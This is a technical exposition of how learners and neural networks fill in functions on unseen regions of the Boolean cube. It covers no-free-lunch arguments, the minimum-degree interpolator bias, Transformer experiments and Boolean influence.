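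A coarser option is to reject the entire test set. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require a learner to be accurate whenever it accepts, and to accept whenever the training and test inputs have the same distribution. One of their methods compares the averages of all monomials up to some degree between the training and test inputs. For the withheld regions described earlier, it would catch a frozen coordinate at degree 1, since the average of xₖ is 1 in training and 0 over the whole cube. It would catch the parity constraint only at degree 3, since no pair of coordinates reveals it. The method's guarantee therefore covers only targets that polynomials of the tested degree can closely bound from above and below.

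Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that these two options are equivalent when nothing is assumed about the training distribution. Any efficient learner that rejects whole test sets can be converted into one that rejects individual inputs (a PQ learner). When the original learner rejects, it has distinguished test inputs from training inputs, at least weakly. The conversion amplifies this distinction to divide the domain into regions of mostly test inputs, which it rejects, regions of mostly training inputs, and regions where the original learner accepts. For a frozen coordinate, the natural division is the two halves of the cube. The equivalence also implies that rejecting whole test sets is computationally hard for classes as basic as halfspaces, which label an input by comparing a weighted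 sum of its coordinates with a threshold, because PQ learning was already known to be hard for them.

Assumptions about the training distribution make the problem easier. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster PQ learner for DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) when the training inputs are uniform over the Boolean cube. The method compares averages of the learned classifier multiplied by low-degree polynomials and removes test inputs that make those averages too large. But a uniform distribution over the whole cube gives every input positive probability, so it has no blind spots, even if a realistic sample would miss many inputs.

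In all of these models, a learner can avoid errors by abstaining where its training data don't determine the answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which extends abstention to learning from demonstrations, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or allowing the learner not to act in some situations. The networks in Abbe and colleagues' experiments cannot abstain. They output a number on every unseen input, and the unseen error includes all of these outputs.

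## Why the training data do not determine the target

Suppose that coordinate xₖ equals +1 in every training input. Choose any function D on the cube and add (1 − xₖ)D to the target:

g(x) = f(x) + (1 − xₖ) D(x)

In the formula g = f + (1 − xₖ)D, the factor 1 − xₖ is zero on the seen region, so g matches f on every training input, whatever D is. On the unseen region the factor is 2, so g differs from f by 2D. Abbe and colleagues use this form to describe the interpolators, and it covers all of them. If g is any function that matches f whenever xₖ = +1, then choosing D = (g − f)/2 makes the formula true on the whole cube.

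Setting D = 0 gives the target f, and D = −f gives xₖf. If f = f₀ + xₖf₁, then D = f₁ gives the frozen function f₀ + f₁.

The weights in the Fourier-Walsh expansion show the same ambiguity. Because freezing xₖ merges monomials in pairs, the training data fix only the sum of the two weights in each pair. For the majority of three with voter 1 frozen, the sums are:

- 1/2 for 1 and x₁
- 1/2 for x₂ and x₁x₂
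- 1/2 for x₃ and x₁x₃
- −1/2 for x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃

Majority assigns each sum entirely to the monomial of odd degree, while the frozen function assigns it entirely to the monomial without x₁. Splitting each sum evenly between the two monomials also fits the data perfectly, and gives a function that outputs 0 on every unseen input.

With four coordinates, one of them frozen, there are 8 seen and 8 unseen inputs. Each unseen input can have the label +1 or −1, so 2⁸ = 256 functions with values ±1, called completions here, fit the training data. With d coordinates, one of them frozen, the number of completions is 2 to the power 2ᵈ⁻¹, so the eleven-bit pointer task with one frozen bit has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If outputs can be any real number, infinitely many functions fit the training data even when only one input is unseen.

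### Polynomials that vanish on the seen region

The factor 1 − xₖ works because it is zero on the whole seen region. Polynomials with this property exist for any other withheld region too. One such polynomial, v, is the sum of the polynomials that each equal 1 at one unseen input and 0 at every other input. It is 1 on the unseen region and 0 on the seen region, and every interpolator has the form f + Dv for some function D. For a frozen coordinate, v = (1 − xₖ)/2, which is half the earlier factor.

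Using several polynomials is sometimes more convenient than using one. Suppose the inputs have three coordinates and training includes only those with at most one −1. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), (1 − x₁)(1 − x₃) and (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) are all zero on every training input, and at least one of them is nonzero on each unseen input. An interpolator is the target plus any multiples of these three polynomials, where the multipliers can be functions of the input.

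The vanishing ideal of a region is the set of all polynomials that are zero everywhere on it. This set is an ideal because the sum of two members is also zero on the region, and so is the product of a member and any polynomial. Two functions fit the same training data if and only if their difference belongs to the vanishing ideal of the seen region.

Abbe and colleagues work through the case where the target is the majority of three and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then always +1, so

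(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0

on the seen region. The interpolators are Maj + D(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Only two inputs are unseen, −−+ and −−−. At both, the product is 4 and the majority is −1, so the interpolator outputs −1 + 4D. The table lists the four choices that keep the outputs at +1 and −1.

| D | Output at −−+ | Output at −−− | The rule in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Majority |
| 1/2 | +1 | +1 | +1 if voters 1 and 2 agree, otherwise voter 3's vote |
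| (1 + x₃)/4 | +1 | −1 | +1 if voter 3 votes +1, or if voters 1 and 2 both do |
| (1 − x₃)/4 | −1 | +1 | Majority, except that voters 1 and 2 both voting −1 reverses voter 3's vote |

The first three are voting rules that a committee could plausibly adopt, and they agree on all six permitted inputs. A network can also learn a function that is not a voting rule. For example, the choice D = x₃/2 gives the minimum-degree interpolator, which outputs +1 at −−+ and −3 at −−−.

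Expanding the product in the constraint gives 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂ = 0, so x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the seen region. A learner can replace one with the other anywhere in its expansion without changing the training error.

### The no-free-lunch argument

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that, on average over all targets, there is no general reason to prefer one completion over another. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied this even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data. Under losses such as the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers, choosing the algorithm that does worst on held-out data is just as good on average over all targets.

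For a frozen coordinate the argument has three premises:

1. The predictor has zero training error.
2. Nothing restricts the target on the unseen region, so every completion is possible.
3. All completions are equally likely.

The conclusion is that every predictor with outputs +1 and −1 is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. To see why, pick one of the 8 unseen inputs in the four-coordinate example. Among the 256 completions, 128 label it +1 and 128 label it −1, so either prediction is wrong 128 times. The same is true of the other seven inputs. In fact the whole distribution of mistakes is the same for every predictor:

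| Mistakes on the 8 unseen inputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of completions | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, prove a version of the theorem that covers any number of coordinates frozen at +1. They state it for every loss function, but it holds only for those whose total over the possible labels is the same for every prediction. The zero-one loss meets this condition, but the squared error does not. If the labels are −1, 0 and +1, predicting 0 gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which total 2, whereas predicting +1 gives 4, 1 and 0, which total 5.

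This matters for the unseen error, which is a squared error. If an unseen label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, an output p has an expected squared error of

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = 1 + p²

Equal weighting therefore makes all guesses of +1 or −1 equally good, and it makes an output of 0 better than any of them.

### Testing the premises

On average, a predictor with zero training error is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, and so is one that ignores the training data. Fitting the data removes mistakes only on the seen region, which lowers the average share of wrong answers over the whole cube to a quarter.

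The conclusion holds under a weaker condition than equal likelihood. Each completion can be paired with the one that has the opposite label on every unseen input. Any predictor's mistakes on the two add up to 8, so it averages 4 mistakes if the two completions in each pair are equally likely, even if some pairs are far more likely than others.

The assumption that opposites are equally likely needs justification. Under a uniform distribution, each unseen label is in effect a fair coin toss, independent of the seen labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes this as a scenario in which learning is impossible. On this view the theorem is nearly circular, since it assumes that the seen region is uninformative about the unseen one and concludes that no learner can use the first to predict the second.

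*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the uniform distribution over targets as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. The chapter adds that a non-uniform distribution doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, because it might favor a rival. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply that anyone who declares all algorithms equivalent must first justify averaging uniformly over targets. They offer a weaker statement that needs no average, which is that any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

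Suppose coordinate xₖ is frozen at +1 in the training data, so that it equals −1 on every unseen input. If an algorithm outputs a function g with values +1 and −1, it gets every unseen input wrong when the target is xₖg, while an algorithm that always outputs xₖg gets them all right. This holds however likely such a target is, so rejecting a uniform distribution over targets doesn't remove the ambiguity.

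There is good evidence that real targets are not uniformly distributed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a universal bias toward targets that a short program can describe. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the uniform assumption on actual datasets. Under that assumption, the chance that a string of labels can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which for 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. Yet they used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, far below the length that random labels would need.

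Networks also heavily favor some ways of filling in the missing labels over others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of seven-bit functions and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label those other inputs, the same number as if one of the seven bits had been frozen. A learner that picked one of these labelings uniformly at random did no better than chance. Networks with a strong bias toward simple functions did well on simple targets, but their error on these targets rose significantly when the researchers weakened the bias by enlarging the random starting weights.

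Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable before training as the average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so complex functions still dominated. A non-uniform distribution wasn't enough, as Wolpert's point would suggest.

None of this resolves the case of a frozen coordinate. Goldblum and colleagues' argument concerns problems on which a learner generalizes poorly, which they distinguish from test samples that come from a different distribution. A preference for simplicity can also favor the wrong completion. When voter 1 is frozen in the majority of three, the frozen function is arguably simpler than the target because it involves only two voters, but it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs.

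The remaining premise is that nothing restricts the target. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms should be seen as taking two inputs, the data and a model that restricts what the target may look like. The algorithms' guarantees are then relative to the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, which adds a weighted sum of the coordinates to a constant and outputs the sign. If some coordinates never vary in training, the data can't determine their weights. But if all the weights are known in advance, the classifier only has to learn the constant, which it can do from the training data.

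### Limiting the degree

One way to narrow the candidates is to limit the target's degree to at most m. If two functions within this limit agree on the seen region, their difference also has degree at most m and vanishes there. The limit therefore leaves a single candidate exactly when the zero polynomial is the only polynomial of degree at most m that vanishes on the seen region.

With a frozen coordinate, 1 − xₖ already has degree 1, so a degree limit of 1 or more can't tell the constant 1 from xₖ. On four coordinates, a limit of 1 leaves one free number in the interpolator, a limit of 2 leaves four and a limit of 3 leaves seven, compared with eight when there is no limit. (It can help to know as well that the target only outputs +1 and −1. The only such functions of degree at most 1 are the constants ±1 and the single coordinates ±xᵢ, so if the training labels always equal x₂, the target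 must be x₂. If they are always +1, it could still be 1 or xₖ.)

The situation is different when training includes every input with at most r entries of −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that the values of any function on these inputs fix a unique function of degree at most r. Their proof has two steps:

- Among any r + 1 coordinates, at least one is +1 on every seen input, so the product of the r + 1 factors (xᵢ − 1) is zero. Expanding it expresses the product of those coordinates through monomials of lower degree. Repeating the substitution brings any function down to degree r or less without changing its values on the seen region.
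- There are exactly as many monomials of degree at most r as there are seen inputs, because choosing the coordinates of a monomial is the same as choosing which entries are −1. Finding the weights is thus a system with as many equations as unknowns. The substitution shows that it has a solution for every possible list of labels, and a square system with that property never has more than one.

For r = 1 and four coordinates, the seen inputs are ++++ and the four inputs with a single −1. A function of degree at most 1 has five weights, one for the constant and one for each coordinate. Changing a coordinate from +1 to −1 changes the output by −2 times its weight, so comparing the output at ++++ with the other four outputs gives the coordinate weights, and the output at ++++ then gives the constant. These five inputs are therefore enough to determine any function of degree at most 1, but the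 eight seen inputs in the frozen-coordinate case are not, because xₖ has the same value in all of them.

The theorem always provides a function of degree at most r, but this function equals the target only if the target also has degree at most r. For example, when the target is the majority of three coordinates and r = 1, every training label is +1. The function is then the constant 1, which is wrong on all four unseen inputs. The error can be far larger when the target is a parity of many coordinates.

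### Using symmetry

Another way to restrict the target is to assume that it treats some inputs alike. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Sums of short numbers don't determine how later digits contribute to the result unless we also assume that addition works the same way at every position.

A function on the cube is permutation-invariant if reordering the coordinates never changes its output, so the output depends only on the number of −1s. Majority and parity over all coordinates are both permutation-invariant. With one coordinate frozen at +1, the training inputs include every number of −1s from 0 to d − 1, so every unseen input except the one with all −1s is a reordering of a seen input. In the four-coordinate example, permutation invariance reduces the 256 completions to two, which differ only at −−−−.

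For majority with an odd number of voters, a second symmetry determines the label of the remaining input, all −1s. If every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so f(−x) = −f(x). The training data include the input with all +1s, labeled +1, so the input with all −1s must be labeled −1.

This sign-flip symmetry is enough to determine the target even without permutation invariance. Every unseen input has xₖ = −1, so reversing all its signs gives an input with xₖ = +1, whose label is known. The same result follows from the expansion, because a function with this symmetry contains only monomials of odd degree. Each pair that the training data can't separate has one monomial of odd degree and one of even degree, so the even one has weight zero and the odd one's weight equals the pair's known sum.

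How much an assumption helps depends on which inputs are missing. The table compares the four kinds of withheld region on a cube with three coordinates.

| Inputs withheld if | Completions with values +1 and −1 | Highest degree limit that leaves one interpolator | Completions left by permutation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ = x₂ = −1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
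| Two or three entries are −1 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Sign-flip symmetry would leave just one completion in every row. On larger cubes, it helps less when the training data limit the number of −1s. With 20 coordinates and at most five −1s in training, flipping all the signs gives only inputs with 15 or more −1s, so the target remains undetermined on inputs with 6 to 14.

The training data can sometimes show that an assumption of permutation invariance is false, since two seen inputs with the same number of −1s might have different labels. But when a coordinate is frozen, the data can never contradict sign-flip symmetry, because the sign-flipped version of each seen input lies outside the seen region. A learner has to get this symmetry from elsewhere, such as the architecture or a penalty in the training loss.

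The learner also needs information about which coordinates the symmetry covers. The majority vote of three of the 40 coordinates stays the same when those three are reordered, but it can change when one of them is swapped with one of the other 37. If one of the three voters is frozen at +1 in the training data, the training labels depend only on the other two, so they don't show that the frozen coordinate affects the target.

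## Which interpolator trained networks choose

In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues propose that a trained network learns the interpolator that puts as little weight as possible on high-degree monomials. They prove this for a few simple models and test it experimentally on others.

### The degree profile

The degree profile of a function lists its total squared weight at each degree, from the highest degree to the lowest. For the majority of three, it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). Of two profiles, the lower one has the smaller number at the first entry where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the lowest profile.

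A rule based only on a function's maximum degree would be too coarse. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is frozen at +1. The table gives the squared weights of four functions that fit the training data.

| Interpolator | Degree 3 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ (the target) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
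| x₂ + x₃x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ have degree 2, so maximum degree can't separate them. The degree profile favors x₂ + x₃x₄, which has less squared weight at degree 2.

Abbe and colleagues give another example in which x₁ always equals x₂ during training and the target is x₁ + x₂. The functions 2x₁ and 2x₂ also fit, and all three have degree 1. The rule selects x₁ + x₂ because its squared weight at that degree is 2, while 2x₁ and 2x₂ each have 4. When two coordinates are interchangeable in the data, the rule therefore splits the weight between them rather than favoring functions that use few coordinates.

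In this example, the average of 2x₁ and 2x₂ is x₁ + x₂, which has a lower profile than either. The same step proves that the minimum-degree interpolator is always unique. Suppose that two different interpolators g and h have the same profile. Their average also fits the data, because g and h both equal the target on the seen region. If g has weight a on some monomial and h has weight b, the squared weight of the average is

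((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

The last term is positive whenever a and b differ. So at the highest degree where g and h have different weights, their average has less squared weight than either, and at higher degrees it has the same. The average therefore has a lower profile than both g and h, so neither had the lowest one.

When xₖ is frozen, monomials that differ only by a factor of xₖ become equivalent on the training data. The degree profile is lowest when each such pair's whole weight is on the monomial without xₖ, so the minimum-degree interpolator is the frozen function. If networks learn this interpolator, they ignore a coordinate that never varied in training. The domain adaptation bound was exact for the majority target under this same assumption.

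### Models with proofs

A random-feature model is a two-layer network in which only the second layer trains:

g(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here σ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as a polynomial. The first-layer parameters wᵢ and bᵢ keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the N numbers aᵢ. When the aᵢ start at zero, gradient descent finds the interpolator with the smallest sum of squares of the aᵢ.

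Abbe and colleagues show that, with very many random features and under suitable conditions on σ, each unit of squared weight on monomials of degree k adds an amount of order dᵏ to this sum, where d is the ambient dimension. As d grows, high-degree weight adds far more to the sum than any low-degree substitute.

For a rough illustration, suppose the target is x₁x₂ with x₁ frozen. An interpolator that uses only these two coordinates has the form

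(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂

The leakage α is the share of the replaceable monomial x₁x₂ that the interpolator keeps instead of substituting x₂. If the penalties on the squared coefficients of x₂ and x₁x₂ were exactly d and d², where d is the number of coordinates, the total penalty would be d(1 − α)² + d²α². This is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1), which is about 0.06 for 15 coordinates and 0.02 for 40. The actual penalties also include constants that depend on the activation function.

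The theorem applies to the sparse setup, with P relevant coordinates. As the number of features and then the ambient dimension d go to infinity, the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator at every input. The activation function must give every monomial of degree k, for k up to P, a mean-square weight of order d⁻ᵏ in a typical random feature. The polynomial (1 + z)ᵏ satisfies this for degrees up to k. The theorem also depends on the inputs having two values, and Pushkin and colleagues show that it can fail when inputs take more values and enter the model as plain integers.

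ReLU, a very common activation function that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, doesn't meet the condition. It gives too little weight to monomials of odd degree 3 or higher, so a monomial of degree 3 can be penalized about as heavily as one of degree 4. The model is still biased toward degree 1 over degree 2 and degree 2 over degree 3, but not clearly toward degree 3 over degree 4.

To test this, Abbe and colleagues trained random-feature models on x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ with x₀ frozen. (These experiments number the coordinates from 0.) With the activation (1 + z)⁶, the model learned the minimum-degree interpolator, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. With ReLU, it replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂ but gave equal weights to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅, which is a leakage of one half. More broadly, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that modern networks' preference for simple functions depends on design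 choices, particularly the activation function.

Abbe and colleagues also prove the rule for two types of linear network when one coordinate, xₖ, is frozen at +1. The target is a constant plus a weighted sum of coordinates. Because xₖ never changes, the network only has to match the sum of the constant and the weight on xₖ, and it can store that sum in a bias parameter or in its own weight on xₖ. The minimum-degree interpolator stores all of it in the bias.

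In a diagonal linear network, the weight on each coordinate is a product of L parameters, one per layer, while the bias is a single parameter. If all parameters start near zero, the gradient for each factor in a product is tiny, because it is proportional to the product of the other factors. The gradient for the bias has no such factor, so the bias absorbs nearly the whole sum before the weight on xₖ has had time to grow. For any depth of at least two, Abbe and colleagues prove that training with infinitely small steps reaches zero error and leaves a weight on xₖ below any chosen tolerance, provided the random starting values are small enough. (With a single layer the argument fails, since the bias and the weight on xₖ then have equal gradients.)

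The second type is a fully connected two-layer network. The leftover weight on xₖ again vanishes as the starting values shrink, but the proof requires that the second layer start larger than the first and that the target depend on at least one coordinate that varies in training. For deeper networks, this is a conjecture. In a supporting experiment with four layers and 13 coordinates, the last layer's bias captured more of the target's constant as the researchers reduced the starting scale.

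### Experiments on 15 bits

None of these proofs covers a Transformer, or any nonlinear network that trains all of its layers. A Transformer is an architecture built around attention, in which each position in the input takes a weighted average of information from other positions. For these networks the evidence is experimental, and Abbe and colleagues' main experiments use inputs of 15 bits, few enough to train on every input in the seen region. Two of their targets are

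| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Target | x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₀x₂ | x₀x₁ |
| Inputs withheld if | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₀ = x₁ = −1 |
| Training inputs | 16,384 | 24,576 |
| Equalities in training | x₀x₁ = x₂, x₁x₂ = x₀, x₀x₂ = x₁ | x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Minimum-degree interpolator | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |

In f₁, the parity constraint lets a single coordinate replace each product of two coordinates. The function f₂ is the parity of two bits, and forbidding one pattern of those bits lets a sum replace their product.

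The researchers trained each of four kinds of network ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also computed the learned functions' weights on the monomials.

The Transformer was a 12-layer encoder, so every position could draw on every other. On both targets it learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator, with weights near zero on the products. The random-feature model, with 8,192 features, did the same apart from a small leakage. It used ReLU, but both targets only involve replacing degree 2 with degree 1, where ReLU still favors the lower degree.

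The other two kinds of network leaked more, keeping a visible share of the products alongside the low-degree substitutes. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, with four hidden layers. The other was a mean-field network, a wide two-layer network whose output is the average over its 65,536 neurons.

What does a given leakage mean for the output? For f₂, a leaky interpolator has the form

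(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁

and at the withheld pattern x₀ = x₁ = −1 it outputs −3 + 4α, where the target is +1. The sign is therefore wrong until leakage exceeds 3/4. With a leakage of one half, the output is −1.

Abbe and colleagues repeated the f₂ experiment with 40 coordinates, training on 32,768 random inputs from the seen region instead of all of them. The random-feature model's leakage fell, as the theorem would suggest, but the other three networks' leakage hardly changed. They also trained the networks on the majority of three of the 40 coordinates, using only inputs where the first two of the three were not both −1. The random-feature model learned the minimum-degree interpolator, and the Transformer came close. The MLP and the mean-field network leaked considerably more. None of the four networks recovered the true majority, even though it is more symmetric than the minimum-degree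 interpolator.

These are small experiments from 2023 and 2024, on networks trained from scratch to compute a single function. They also don't fully isolate the effect of architecture, because the Transformer was trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, while the others used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) contrasts MLPs and Transformers under identical training conditions, though on parity tasks with noisy inputs.

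### Conditions that weaken the rule

The size of the training steps affects leakage, at least for MLPs. On f₂, larger steps produced more leakage until training became unstable. The leakage stayed below one half at every step size Abbe and colleagues tried, so the MLP's output at the withheld pattern was still closer to −3 than to the correct +1.

Changing the Transformer's attention had a larger effect in some cases. With causal attention, which is standard in language models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Transformers also usually include position embeddings, which are learned numbers that mark each input coordinate's position. Abbe and colleagues made the attention causal and trained the network on the product of two of the 16 coordinates, both with and without position embeddings. One of the two coordinates was frozen, so a leakage of 0 corresponds to the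 frozen function and a leakage of 1 to the target.

| Target | Frozen coordinate | Leakage without position embeddings | Leakage with position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| x₀x₁ | x₁ | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₄ | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| x₁₄x₁₅ | x₁₅ | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₂ | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| x₂x₈ | x₈ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₇ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| x₇x₁₃ | x₁₃ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

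Without position embeddings, the rule failed in two of the eight placements, when the frozen coordinate was at the start or end of the input. Even in those cases, the network did not learn the target. With x₀ frozen and a leakage of α, the output on the unseen region is (1 − 2α)x₁. For α = 0.55 this is −0.1x₁, which has the same sign as the target, −x₁, but is close to zero. Abbe and colleagues have no explanation for the dependence on placement. They argue that causal attention is an unnatural choice for unordered inputs. That is reasonable for Boolean targets, but we can't infer from it what language models would do.

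The rule can also hold less closely when few coordinates are irrelevant. Abbe and colleagues trained on x₀x₁x₂x₃ with x₀ frozen and varied the ambient dimension. With only the four relevant coordinates, the encoder Transformer almost recovered the true function. As they added irrelevant coordinates, its leakage fell rapidly and it soon learned x₁x₂x₃. On x₀x₁ with one pattern forbidden, however, the Transformer stayed close to the rule even at small ambient dimensions. The random-feature model approached the rule only as the dimension grew, broadly in line with the rough calculation above, which gives a leakage of 1/3 at d = 2.

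### A Transformer that used its frozen bits

The clearest counterexample comes from the logical AND, which outputs 1 if every input bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder-only Transformer, the causal type used in language models, on the AND of 20 bits. The last five bits were always 1 in training. Half of the training examples were all 1s, and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits.

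At test time, the single 0 could appear only among the last five bits. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those bits, so it would output 1 on every test input and be right only on the half that were all 1s. The Transformer was right on every test input. It had treated the frozen bits like the others, although no training example showed that they affected the output.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with a different measure of simplicity, the length of a program in RASP-L. This is a small programming language whose operations correspond to computations that a Transformer can easily represent and learn. The AND of all 20 bits is a one-line program that searches the input for a 0, and a single attention layer can carry it out. Ignoring the last five bits would take an extra instruction. On this account, a Transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data,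 which here is the true target. The explanation is specific to Transformers, and Zhou and colleagues note that MLPs do not show the same result.

They do not present the result as a refutation, since neither side claims that its rule holds in every setting. Abbe and colleagues reply that it is a boundary case, because the target depends on all 20 coordinates, and they expect the minimum-degree rule to hold again once there are enough irrelevant coordinates, as it did for the product of four bits.

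The reply is plausible, but it rests on experiments with parities, not AND. The AND task also differs from the main experiments in two other ways. It uses causal attention, which can weaken the rule by itself, and it has only 16 distinct training inputs, whereas generalization on the unseen would train the network on all 32,768 inputs whose last five bits are all 1. Finding out which difference matters would require changing one at a time.

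### Newer evidence on Transformers

Much recent work on simplicity in Transformers measures sensitivity instead of degree. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of coordinates that would change the output if flipped individually. Its average over the cube equals the sum of the Boolean influences of all coordinates. For a function with values +1 and −1, that sum is the total of the squared weights, each multiplied by the degree of its monomial, so low-degree functions have low average sensitivity.

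But a preference for low sensitivity can favor an interpolator other than the minimum-degree one. For the target x₀x₁x₂x₃ with x₀ again frozen, the minimum-degree interpolator x₁x₂x₃ has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any of its three coordinates always changes the output. A function that equals x₁x₂x₃ on the seen region and +1 on the whole unseen region has an average sensitivity of 2, even though it also depends on x₀. Evidence that networks prefer low sensitivity is therefore only indirect evidence for the minimum-degree rule.

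That indirect evidence is fairly strong. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost every Transformer with random parameters has some inputs of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. A parity has no such inputs, so random parameters almost never produce one at large lengths. In the paper's experiments, the skew toward low sensitivity persisted after training. However, the theorem concerns only very long inputs, and it also rules out a function that copies the first bit, which the trained Transformers learned reliably at moderate lengths.

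*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a practical drawback of this preference. The researchers trained Transformers on inputs with random bit errors but labels computed from the correct bits. The function that best predicts those labels from the noisy bits is often less sensitive than the target. Across 3,200 random functions of a few relevant bits, the Transformers tended to recover the target less well as this difference in sensitivity grew. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) points out that average sensitivity doesn't extend easily to real-valued functions, and proposes a measure based on noise instead.

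In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on the 15-bit tasks. They built on Abbe and colleagues' code but used a smaller Transformer, with four layers, and five random seeds. On f₂, the standard network was right on every seen input and wrong on every unseen one.

Judging by their squared errors, these networks seem to have leaked more than the earlier ones. On f₂, the exact minimum-degree interpolator would have a mean squared error of 4 over the whole cube, and a leakage of α multiplies this by (1 − α)². Ma and colleagues report an error of 1.41 over their test inputs. If those inputs cover the cube evenly and leakage accounts for all of the error, α is about 0.4, still well below the 3/4 needed for a correct sign. The same calculation gives an α of about 0.4 for the majority of three with one pattern forbidden, and about 0.12 for f₁, where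 the error on the unseen region was 14.98 and the exact rule would give 19.25. The smaller network or the different training schedule could explain the difference from the 2024 results, but no experiment has separated the two.

On the majority task, a small difference in leakage can change the accuracy score. For leakage between 0 and 1, the network's sign is always correct at the withheld inputs where voter 3 votes −1, but it is correct where voter 3 votes +1 only if leakage exceeds one half. A run therefore scores either 50% or 100% on the unseen region. The reported average was 60% with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is what four runs at 50% and one at 100% would produce.

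Ma and colleagues then added a mask to the attention and set its starting values to favor the interactions that the target depends on. The mask is a table of numbers that raises or lowers how much each position draws on every other position. On f₂, this raised accuracy on the unseen region from 0% to 100%, and on f₁ it cut the unseen error from 14.98 to 5.44. A mask with random starting values made no difference on f₂, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain.

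The starting values also had to be large. Accuracy on the unseen region of f₂ stayed at 0% with a strength of 1 or 5, averaged 59% at 10, with wide variation between runs, and reached 100% at 20. When Ma and colleagues instead built the same attention pattern into the network's ordinary parameters, training soon erased it, and accuracy was again 0%. The successful masks required knowing in advance which coordinates interact, which they acknowledge is in effect an oracle assumption.

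## Boolean influence as the measure of test error

If a trained network ignores a coordinate that was frozen in training, its test error depends on how much that coordinate matters to the target. The Boolean influence measures this, and anyone who knows the target can calculate it without training a network.

Boolean influence comes from the study of voting. According to O'Donnell, the geneticist Penrose introduced it in 1946, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Banzhaf sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns zero influence, meaning their votes could never change a result. A network trained only on records in which such a town voted yes could ignore that town's vote without increasing its test error.

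### Two definitions that agree

For a target function f with values +1 and −1, the influence of coordinate k, written Infₖ(f), is the probability that flipping xₖ changes the output at a uniformly random input. For the majority of three inputs, each coordinate has influence 1/2, because flipping one input changes the majority only when the other two disagree, which happens half the time.

The other definition uses the Fourier-Walsh expansion:

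Infₖ(f) = Σ f̂(T)², summed over the sets T that contain k

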